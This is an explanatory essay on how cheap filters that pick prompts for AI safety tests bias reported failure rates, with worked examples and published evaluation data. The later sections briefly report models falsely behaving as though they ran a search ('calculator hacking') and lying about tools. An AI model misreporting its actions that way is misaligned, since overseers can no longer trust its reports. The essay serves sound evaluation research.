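# Selection bias when cheap filters decide which AI safety tests are run

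## Why cheap filters choose safety tests, and what the tests are meant to measure

In a safety test of a language model, an evaluator sends the model a prompt and decides whether the response is a failure, such as usable instructions for a weapon or a false claim to have run a search. The failure rate is the share of tested prompts that produce failures. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Evaluators can't test every prompt that users might send, so they test a sample. They often choose it with a filter, a program that takes little compute to run and looks for prompts that seem likely to cause failures. Selection bias is the error that arises when the chosen prompts differ from the rest in how often, or in what way, the model fails on them.

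### The price of random testing

A random sample would avoid this error, but it takes a great many tests when failures are rare. Suppose the model fails on a share p of prompts. The chance that n random tests find no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. That chance is still about 37% after 1/p tests and falls to about 5% only after 3/p. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit ε therefore needs about 3/ε tests without a single failure. That means 300 tests for a limit of 1%, 30,000 for one in 10,000, and three million for one in a million.

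Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, put the minimum at 1/ε and illustrate it with a self-driving car. If one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the manufacturer has to drive at least 100 million test miles before it can trust the car. (Their appendix puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p tests at over 50%, but the formula printed beside it gives the 13.5% above.) In their experiments, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so it took more than 300,000 random episodes, more than in all of its training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 had not fallen by the end of random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36.

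The same arithmetic applies to conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, and warns that this method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million.

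Each of these tests requires running the model and judging the result. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. At that price, a thousand-token answer costs five cents, and three million such answers cost $150,000, not including grading.

Agents, which work through many steps with tools, cost much more to test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per run. These benchmarks measure ability, not safety, but a safety test of an agent needs the same kind of run. At that price, confirming a limit of one in 10,000 would cost about $55,000, and confirming a limit of one in a million would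 cost about $5.5 million. Costs also vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports between $0.08 and $32 per task on a single coding benchmark, depending on the model and the software around it.

Grading a test can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, one attempt costs about $400 in model fees, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Grading that attempt costs $66 with a small model as judge and about $830 with a stronger one. Time is also short. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks.

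### From pool to reported rate

Evaluators cut these costs by putting a cheap step in front of the expensive ones. The usual procedure runs like this:

1. The evaluator assembles a pool of candidate prompts, for example from logged conversations or public datasets.
2. A filter gives every prompt in the pool a score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the target model (the model whose safety is in question) fails on that prompt.
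3. Prompts with high scores go to the target model. The remaining prompts form the rejected set, and the target model normally never receives them.
4. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each response is a failure.
5. The evaluator divides the number of failures by the number of tests, or by the size of the pool, and reports the result as a failure rate.

Filters come in several forms. One is a small model that screens every item for a larger one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide which of 1.5 million conversations Claude Opus 4.5 would grade. Another is a test set of prompts on which earlier models failed, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use as a baseline in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Uesato and colleagues use a third form,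 a predictor that learns from weaker versions of the target model, which fail more often and so supply more examples of failure.

The procedure varies across these cases. In the study of Claude conversations, the responses already existed, so the screener saved only the work of judging them. A test set of old failures has no visible scoring step, but it is still filtered, because any prompt that earlier models handled well in effect scores zero. All of these methods rely on the target model failing where a cheap filter predicts it will.

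### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

How much it matters when that bet goes wrong depends on what the evaluator wants from the test. In failure search, the aim is to find a case in which the target model fails, and one case is enough. A developer may want an example to debug or train against, or an outside tester may want to refute the claim that a model never does a certain thing. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the evaluator already knew every prompt's true chance of failure, the fastest search would be to run the prompt most likely to cause a failure repeatedly until the model fails. That search would give no information about how common failures are.

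Estimating the overall failure rate requires much more. Failures fall into failure modes, which are groups with a common cause or form, such as giving in to role-play or agreeing with a user's delusion. The evaluator has to give every failure mode some chance of appearing among the tests, and has to know that chance. If a prompt had a one-in-ten chance of selection and the target model fails on it, the evaluator can count that failure ten times to represent similar prompts that weren't selected. Without knowing the chance, the evaluator can't tell how many times to count the failure, and no weighting can account for a failure mode that had no chance of appearing in the tests.

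The same filter can be good for finding a failure and bad for estimating how often failures occur. Suppose it gives high scores to role-play prompts and low scores to conversations with deluded users, so the conversations are never tested. This hardly matters when searching for a failure, as long as role-play produces one soon. But an estimate of the failure rate will leave out any failures in conversations with deluded users.

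According to Williams and colleagues, developers generally use the same pre-release test suites both to stress-test a model in situations that almost never occur and to learn which misbehaviours will occur and how often. OpenAI warns readers against confusing the two. Its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant says that the company built the challenging-prompt test around cases its existing models still handled badly, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on challenging prompts and a separate one that forecasts misbehaviour by replaying the company's internal coding traffic. Separating them seems right, though readers who take the challenging-prompt results as a forecast will still be misled.

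### The distribution behind the rate

"The model fails 1% of the time" is incomplete without a reference distribution, the distribution of prompts to which the rate is supposed to apply. If P(x) is the probability of prompt x under that distribution, and f(x) is the chance that the target model fails on x, then the failure rate is the sum of P(x) · f(x) over all prompts. Changing P can therefore change the rate even when the model stays the same.

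The differences can be large. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic. A service used only by programmers would have a very different overall rate from a general chatbot running the same model.

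For a developer, the natural reference distribution is real use, but the developer still has to specify which use is included. Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, excluding enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic. When they instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

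An evaluator can also choose an artificial distribution of prompts on purpose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts from random numbers using a second model's vocabulary, so that many models can be compared on equal terms. The paper cautions that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

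### Chance in the prompts and chance in the answers

In the formula, f(x) is a probability because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a failure on another. A measured failure rate therefore varies with both the prompts the evaluator happened to draw and the answers the model happened to give.

Two imaginary models that each fail 1% of the time show why the distinction matters. The first always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, while the second has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. A good filter can find the first model's bad prompts and avoid nearly all of the testing, but no filter helps with the second, because every prompt is equally risky. Real models fall between these two, and a filter helps only to the extent that risk differs between prompts.

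Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic. With n random prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the measured rate (a measure of how much it would scatter if one repeated the whole test) is

Var(f)/n + E[σ²]/(nK),

where Var(f) is the variation in failure chance between prompts and E[σ²] is the average variation between answers to one prompt. Repeated answers shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where the chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If fresh prompts are available at the same cost per run, they are the better buy, since a larger n shrinks both terms.

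Making the model always choose its most probable next word removes the second kind of chance. Eshra and colleagues do this so that their probabilities refer to prompts alone. Miller advises against it unless that setting is itself the object of study, because it changes the model's behaviour and can shift the average score, from 2/3 to 3/4 in one of his examples. The shift could be drastic for rare failures, because a bad answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries will usually disappear, and the test will then miss the risk it was supposed to measure.

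### Variance, confidence intervals and bias

Variance is easiest to see in a small test. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and many evaluators each try 100 random prompts. About 37% of them will see no failures and report a rate of zero, while about 8% will report 3% or more, even though none of them has made a mistake. With 10,000 prompts each, nearly all would report a rate between 0.8% and 1.2%.

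An evaluator can report this scatter as a confidence interval. Suppose the evaluator finds 20 failures in 1,000 random prompts, a rate of 2%. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000, or about 0.44 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. If the evaluator repeated the sampling and calculation many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With zero failures, this formula gives an interval of no width, so the evaluator uses the 3/ε rule instead. By that rule, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with any rate up to about 0.3%.

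The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but twenty rewordings of one request are not. On a reading benchmark where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

Bias is an error that remains after averaging over any number of repetitions. Suppose half of real traffic is in English, where the target model fails 1% of the time, and half is in other languages, where it fails 3% of the time. The true rate is 2%. An evaluator who tests only English prompts will get about 1%, and running more tests will not correct the error. With 100,000 tests, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.94% to 1.06%, which is narrow but far from 2%.

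## How a filter distorts the measured failure rate

Testing only the prompts that a filter selects goes wrong in the same way as testing only in English. Suppose the filter passes a share s of the pool to the target model. Let p1 be the failure rate among the passed prompts and p0 the failure rate among the rejected ones. In a pool of N prompts, the passed prompts contain sN·p1 failures and the rejected prompts contain (1 − s)N·p0. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the failure rate of the whole pool:

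p = s·p1 + (1 − s)·p0

If the pool is a random sample from the reference distribution, p is the rate the evaluator wants, apart from sampling error. The evaluator knows s and measures p1, but never measures p0. Reporting a single figure therefore means assuming something about p0, which evaluators can easily do without noticing.

Suppose a filter selects a fraction s of a pool of prompts for testing. Let p be the failure rate across the whole pool, p1 the rate among selected prompts, and p0 the rate among rejected prompts. Dividing the number of failures found by the number of tests run gives p1, which equals p only if p0 = p1, meaning the filter is no better than picking prompts at random. Dividing by the size of the pool gives s·p1, which equals p only if p0 = 0, meaning the filter never rejects a prompt that would produce a failure. If the filter is useful but imperfect, p1 is higher than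 p and s·p1 is lower.

The size of the error depends on the miss rate m, the share of all failures that are among the rejected prompts. If the filter passes a share s of the prompts and those fail at rate p1, then s·p1 = (1 − m)·p, where p is the true failure rate across all prompts. Counting rejected prompts as safe gives s·p1, which understates p by a fraction m. Reporting p1 instead multiplies the true rate by (1 − m)/s, which reaches its maximum of 1/s when m = 0.

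### A pool of a million prompts

In a simplified example, the target model always fails on 1,000 of the 1,000,000 prompts in a pool and never on the others, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. The judge makes no mistakes. The failures fall into three modes, A, B and C. The filter passes 50,000 prompts, so s is 5%. It passes most of the prompts that cause mode A failures, half of those that cause mode B and hardly any of those that cause mode C.

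| Failure mode | Failures in the pool | Among passed prompts | Among rejected prompts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 570 | 30 | 5% |
| B | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| C | 100 | 2 | 98 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 722 | 278 | 27.8% |

The evaluator tests all 50,000 prompts that passed the filter and finds 722 failures, a rate of 1.44%, which is about 14 times the true rate. Counting the rejected prompts as safe gives 722 failures in a million prompts, or 0.072%, which is 28% too low. The same method gives 2 mode C failures in a million prompts when there are 100, so it understates that mode's rate by a factor of 50.

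As in the English-only test, neither 95% confidence interval contains the true rate. The interval is 1.34% to 1.55% for the first figure and 0.067% to 0.077% for the second.

Rejected prompts account for more than a quarter of all failures, even though only 278 in 950,000 of them fail, or about one in 3,400, because there are 19 times as many rejected prompts as passed ones. A spot check of 1,000 rejected prompts would find no failures about 75% of the time, so an evaluator might understandably take p0 to be zero. Without any assumption about p0, the tests show only that the true rate is between 0.072%, if every rejected prompt is safe, and 95.07%, if every one fails.

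The gap between p1 and p can be much larger in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced disallowed harassment content about 17.8% of the time on challenging prompts. On replayed conversations broadly representative of recent use, OpenAI estimated a rate of about 0.056% of turns, roughly 320 times lower. These rates aren't exactly p1 and p, since they don't come from one pool, and OpenAI calls the replay method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Still, the worst forecast that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 with this method was off by a factor of 21, which is far too small to explain the gap.

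Occasionally p1 is lower than p. Uesato and colleagues tested their simulated agents from starting positions that had led to failures during training. One humanoid had learned to cope with all of those positions but could still fall from others. Its failure rate from the selected positions (p1) was therefore zero even though its overall failure rate (p) was not, and the researchers had to return to random testing to find a fall.

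### Why an average miss rate hides the worst failure mode

The overall miss rate is the average of the modes' miss rates, weighted by each mode's share of failures: 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 98% = 27.8%. Mode C accounts for only a tenth of the failures, so it adds at most ten percentage points, even if the filter misses every one of them.

A filter can therefore improve on average while getting worse at catching the failure mode it already missed most often. Suppose the evaluator retrains the filter, and the new version catches 99% of mode A failures, 80% of mode B and none of mode C. It now misses 166 failures instead of 278, so the overall miss rate falls from 27.8% to 16.6%. An evaluator who compared the two versions only by overall miss rate would choose the new one, even though it no longer catches any mode C failures.

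The loss matters more if mode C is also the most harmful. If one mode C failure does as much harm as 50 failures in either of the other modes, the original filter misses 28% of the failures but about 86% of the harm.

The mix of failures that the evaluator finds is also misleading. Of the 722 failures found, 79% belong to mode A, 21% to mode B and 0.3% to mode C, while the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Mode C accounts for only two of the failures found, which are easy to dismiss as odd cases. If the budget covers only 5,000 of the passed prompts, there is about an 81% chance that neither appears.

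The skewed mix can then make the filter look better than it is. Suppose the evaluator checks the filter on new failures, collected in the same proportions as those found so far. The filter would miss about 15% of them, roughly half its true miss rate, because almost none come from mode C.

### How one filter can reverse the order of two models

Often the evaluator cares less about the failure rate itself than about whether one model is safer than another. If both models go through the same filter and it has the same miss rate for both, the bias cancels out, since s is the same and p1 = (1 − m)·p/s. But the miss rate depends on a model's failure modes, so it can differ between the two models.

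We can compare the model in the running example, X, with a model Y that fails twice as often but mostly in mode C. We assume that the filter catches the same share of failures in each mode for both models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in mode A | 600 | 200 |
| Failures in mode B | 300 | 100 |
| Failures in mode C | 100 | 1,700 |
| True failure rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Failures among the 50,000 passed prompts | 722 | 274 |
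| Failure rate among passed prompts | 1.44% | 0.55% |
| Rate if rejected prompts count as safe | 0.072% | 0.027% |

The filter catches 190, 50 and 34 of Y's failures in the three modes, 274 in all. Y therefore looks more than two and a half times as safe as X, although it is actually half as safe. The difference is about 14 standard errors, so a significance test would strongly support the wrong ranking. Because the filter catches 72.2% of X's failures and only 13.7% of Y's, Y could fail up to about 5.3 times as often as X and still look safer, provided its mix of failure modes stayed the same.

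Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. The two rates must measure comparable things, and in published comparisons they don't always. In one comparison they examine, a jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safety training) scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. But the first jailbreak's developers had generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

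The comparison of X and Y has no such obvious flaw, since both models get the same prompts and the same judge. It has another problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, which is going from a description to an inference. X failed more often than Y on these 50,000 prompts, but that doesn't show that X fails more often in use, because they are not a random sample of the prompts the models get in use.

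Some evidence suggests that filtered prompts rank real models badly. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's challenging prompts could predict if a new model would produce a given kind of disallowed content more or less often than its predecessor. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, while replaying a random sample of conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. Unequal miss rates would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't show that they caused it. The number of cases is also small, since the challenging prompts cover only nine kinds of content over a few releases.

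The researchers also tried to convert challenging-prompt results into real rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to earlier models' challenging-prompt results and real rates. That should work as long as the new model's miss rate is similar to theirs. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than the conversion in all four categories whose real rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only two of the five whose rates had changed less. Nine categories are weak evidence, but the conversion seems to work best when real rates change little.

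Miss rates are especially likely to differ when the filter comes from one of the models under comparison. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this using measures of ability rather than safety. They used each of 18 language models in turn to remove the questions that were easy for it, then ranked all 18 on the remaining questions. The ranking depended on which model was the filter. Except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, a model dropped several places when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. Some of the changes in rank were probably noise, because on two of the four datasets every model scored between about 35% and 45% after the strongest filters were applied, but noise would not explain why models kept dropping under their own filters and never rose.

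*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a related effect with questions from a judicial exam. The researchers removed questions that one model could answer from the answer options alone, until that model scored 20.4% on the rest, below chance. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone.

In safety tests, this kind of filter tends to make the newest model look safer than it is. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer of its fixed jailbreak prompts than Astra, because attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. An attack that works only on Astra was much less likely to get into the set.

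The same thing can happen when a developer improves a single model. Suppose the developer of X trains it on the failures that the filter finds, and this removes 90% of mode A failures, 80% of mode B and none of mode C. The true number of failures falls 78%, from 1,000 to 220, while the number among passed prompts falls 88%, from 722 to 89. The model is safer, but the estimate that counts rejected prompts as safe has gone from 28% too low to 60% too low, because the filter misses a larger share of the remaining failures.

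### Positivity

Selection bias is usually hard to correct because nobody knows the selection rule. For example, people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it in ways that no one recorded. With a filter, the evaluator has the rule and can run it on any prompt. The filter scores every prompt, including those it rejects, before the target model answers. Among prompts with the same score, those that would cause a failure are therefore as likely to be tested as the others. A close parallel in medicine is verification bias, which arises when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who screen positive.

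The evaluator knows how the filter selects prompts, but the selection lacks what statisticians call positivity, which requires every prompt to have a nonzero chance of entering the test. Uesato and colleagues state the condition more precisely. Let P(x) be the probability that prompt x occurs in use, q(x) the probability of drawing it for a test, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. Weighting each result by P(x)/q(x) gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate provided that P(x)·f(x) = 0 wherever q(x) = 0. The evaluator can therefore safely leave out prompts that never occur in use and prompts on which the model cannot fail. Since nobody knows in advance which prompts are completely safe, q(x) in practice has to be above zero for the whole pool.

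A hard cut-off gives some conversations no chance of being selected. For its GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025, OpenAI built a test set from WildChat by taking the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest in each category of its moderation classifier. The conversation ranked 201st in a category could not be selected through that category. Because selection depended only on the last user message, a conversation that turned dangerous early but ended with a harmless-looking message had no chance either. The test set can serve as a stress test, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate for WildChat as a whole.

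*Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) shows in a simulation that estimates can be unreliable even when we know what drives selection. Selection depended only on known characteristics in every version. In the first version, some units could never enter the sample, like people without internet access in an online survey. In the second, chance decided which units were left out, so any of them could have entered. A regression-based estimator worked well in the second version. In the first, it worked fairly well for one outcome, but for another, non-linear outcome, its confidence intervals contained the true value in only about 30% of runs.

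Estimating p0 by regression carries the same risk. An evaluator could plot the failure rate against the score for the passed prompts and extend the trend below the cut-off. In the running example, that trend would come almost entirely from modes A and B, and there is no reason for mode C to follow it.

*Positivity* (2022) distinguishes groups that cannot enter a sample from groups that could have entered but by chance did not. The two look identical in the data, but remedies for chance absence may not work when selection was impossible. An evaluator can check the filter's settings to find out which case applies, while epidemiologists often have to argue about it.

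Replacing the cut-off with a lottery restores positivity. Prompts with higher scores are more likely to be selected, but every prompt has some chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples this way to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the site's rules. A small constant in the selection formula keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a score are given a typical score. The scores still save a lot of work, since samples drawn using them contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate in a simulation, the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence interval grew by up to 63%. With a hard cut-off, less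 accurate scores would generally have caused more bias.

In the running example, the evaluator could test all 50,000 high-scoring prompts and give each of the other 950,000 a 1% chance of being tested. This adds about 9,500 tests, which find 2.8 of the 278 missed failures on average. With inverse probability weighting, the evaluator counts each failure found this way as 100, so over many runs the estimate averages the true number of failures, 722 + 278 = 1,000. The estimate from a single run can still be far from the true number. In about 37% of runs, the evaluator tests none of the 98 rejected failures in mode C and again reports 2 failures in that mode instead of 100.

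## How many failures filters miss in measured cases

The miss rate of 27.8% in the running example is invented. To measure a real one, an evaluator has to run the expensive test on items the filter rejected. The filter was meant to avoid those runs, so few measurements exist for AI systems. The most direct one comes from the study of Claude conversations. OpenAI has compared forecasts from a filtered test set with what its models did after release, which gives a rough idea of the damage from filtering but not a miss rate. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades and have a standard correction for it.

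### A small model that screens for a larger one

Sharma and colleagues define "disempowerment potential" as the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked for four amplifying factors, such as emotional attachment to the assistant, that could make such harm more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors.

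To validate this step, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that had user feedback. Haiku excluded 78.4% of them. The table shows the share Haiku excluded among the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe.

| Opus found a moderate or severe level of | Share that Haiku excluded |
|---|---|
| Any disempowerment potential | 11.70% |
| Any amplifying factor | 9.01% |
| Either | 12.07% |

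Haiku excluded mild cases more often than moderate and severe ones, so its errors fell mostly where they did least harm.

The combined group in the last row has a higher miss rate than either of its parts because the parts overlap. A conversation with both a disempowerment potential and an amplifying factor counts in each of the first two rows but only once in the third. For the three figures to fit together, Haiku must have been better at catching conversations with both, excluding fewer than 9% of them but more than 12% of those with only one.

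The 21.6% of conversations that Haiku passed contained 88.3% of the cases of disempowerment potential, and the 78.4% it excluded contained the other 11.7%. Cases were therefore 4.09 times as common among passed conversations as overall (88.3/21.6), and 0.149 times as common among excluded ones (11.7/78.4), which makes them about 27 times as common among passed conversations as among excluded ones. Haiku was a good filter, but reporting the rate among passed conversations as the overall rate would still have overstated it fourfold. Counting the excluded conversations as harmless would have understated the overall rate by 12%.

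This filter's task was also easier than most, because it selected finished conversations for grading and could use the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. A filter that selects prompts for an untested model has only the prompts as input, and will probably miss more failures.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately had Haiku exclude conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they believe an assistant should not empower such users. If Opus flagged any of these conversations, they count as misses even though Haiku excluded them as intended.

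The miss rate is also relative to Opus, whose ratings served as the reference standard. On 350 ratings of 50 conversations, Opus chose the same severity level as a human labeller 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can turn a mild case into a moderate one, which changes whether the conversation counts as flagged. Opus's false alarms matter most among the excluded conversations, where they count as misses, because there are so many exclusions. If Opus flagged 400 of the 5,000 conversations for disempowerment potential, about 47 of those would be among the 3,920 exclusions, and a false-alarm rate of only 1.2% on the exclusions would account for all of them. The miss rate also leaves out any case that both models overlooked, a problem discussed in a later section.

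### Old failures against a random sample of traffic

Williams and colleagues describe a method they call deployment simulation, which replays a random sample of recent conversations and has the new model write its own last reply. It correctly predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). This lead rests on only those 13 cases, which span three successive releases.

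Three of the six errors concern extremist content. The challenging prompts produced no such failures in GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so they predicted no change between any of them. Across those four models, the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 to 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Rates this low are uncertain, but the test set could not have detected a change of any size unless a model started failing on its particular prompts. Without extremism, the challenging prompts score 7 of 10, against 9 of 10 for the method they are compared with.

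The simulation was right in five cases where the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. A split this favourable to the simulation would have a probability of about 3% if the two methods were equally good and the cases were independent, but they are not independent, since three of the five again concern extremism. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

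The sizes of the changes are at least as interesting. These are some of the worst mismatches:

| Kind of content | Releases | Failures on challenging prompts | Real failures per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 8.7% to 0.9% | 9.4 to 7.2 |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
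| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |

In the first three rows, failures fell both on the test set and in use, but the improvement was far larger on the test set. The same happens in the running example when the developer trains model X on the failures that the filter finds. The first row is the clearest case, because failures on the test set fell to zero while about six in seven of the real failures remained. In other rows, the two measures agree more closely. For hate, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate on the test set rose from 2.1% to 5.7% and the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

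Williams and colleagues also registered hypotheses in advance about forecasts for GPT-5.4. The second, H2, was that the simulation would forecast failure rates better than estimates converted from the challenging prompts. They scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of failures they later observed, with a heavier penalty for lower probabilities. The simulation scored better in six of nine categories. The test on the average difference gave p = 0.047, meaning that chance alone would produce an advantage this large about 5% of the time.

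They do not treat this as confirmation. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in their own calculation of the challenging-prompt estimates, and correcting it made those estimates better. Before the correction the result was eight of nine, with p = 0.006. With the forecasts that they had registered before the release, it was seven of nine, with p = 0.13. Nearly all of the final advantage comes from three categories in which the converted estimates were much too low:

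| Kind of content | Estimate from challenging prompts | Simulation | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers also expected the simulation to predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior better than the simple assumption that they would match GPT-5.2's. Over all 20 categories, which include misaligned actions such as lying about tools, it did not (p = 0.66). The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a new model behaves much like the old one, the old model's rate is hard to improve on as a prediction, and using it requires no tests of the new model. But nobody knows before release which categories will change.

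The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Selection contributed little to this error. To separate the causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own deployment, so the mix of conversations was right and only the artificial setting could cause errors. Most of the largest errors remained, probably because the replies came from a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves users. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setting, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Sampling prompts uniformly therefore removes selection bias but not errors introduced when the model generates its replies.

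A set of old failures also could not have included a prompt that had caused calculator hacking, because the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues say that an automated audit of the simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. They ran that audit in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is only modest evidence that the method would catch the next new behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in some 700,000 conversations. Even under that assumption, the audit could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000.

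The published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The challenging prompts differ from the random sample in how OpenAI chose them, but also in age and probably in number. The forecasting methods differ too. The simulation gives a rate directly, while the converted estimates depend on a line fitted to only three earlier models. A cleaner experiment would filter one random sample and compare forecasts from the prompts that passed with forecasts from the whole sample. That would also measure the filter's miss rate, which is missing from the published comparison. Still, the filter in the published comparison matters in practice, since OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it was using the challenging prompts for system cards and launch decisions.

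### Verification bias in medicine

Verification bias makes a screening test seem to miss fewer cases than it does, because most people whose cases it misses never have the definitive test, such as a biopsy. Medical papers report a test's sensitivity, the share of cases it catches (one minus the miss rate), and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that doctors chose patients for the definitive test on the basis of the screening result and nothing else related to the disease. Patients with the same screening result then have the same chance of being ill whether or not they had the definitive test. In the terms of a safety test, suppose the evaluator tests n of the rejected prompts and finds k failures. The estimated failure rate among all rejected prompts is k/n, and the estimated miss rate is

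m = (1 − s)·(k/n) / [s·p1 + (1 − s)·(k/n)],

where s is the share of prompts that passed and p1 is their failure rate.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Applying the biopsied patients' cancer rates to everyone with the same scan result gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, which raises the miss rate from 9% to 43%.

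The correction can be unstable. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimated miss rate would have been 23%. It would have been 13% with one cancer and zero with none. The 95% interval for 5 cases in 40 is 4% to 27%, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance. The estimate was much steadier in a real heart study that Cronin and Vickers re-examined. Among 14,273 patients, the study found 32 cases that the screening scan had missed, for a corrected sensitivity of 65%. The sensitivity would have been 68% with 25 such cases and 62% with 40.

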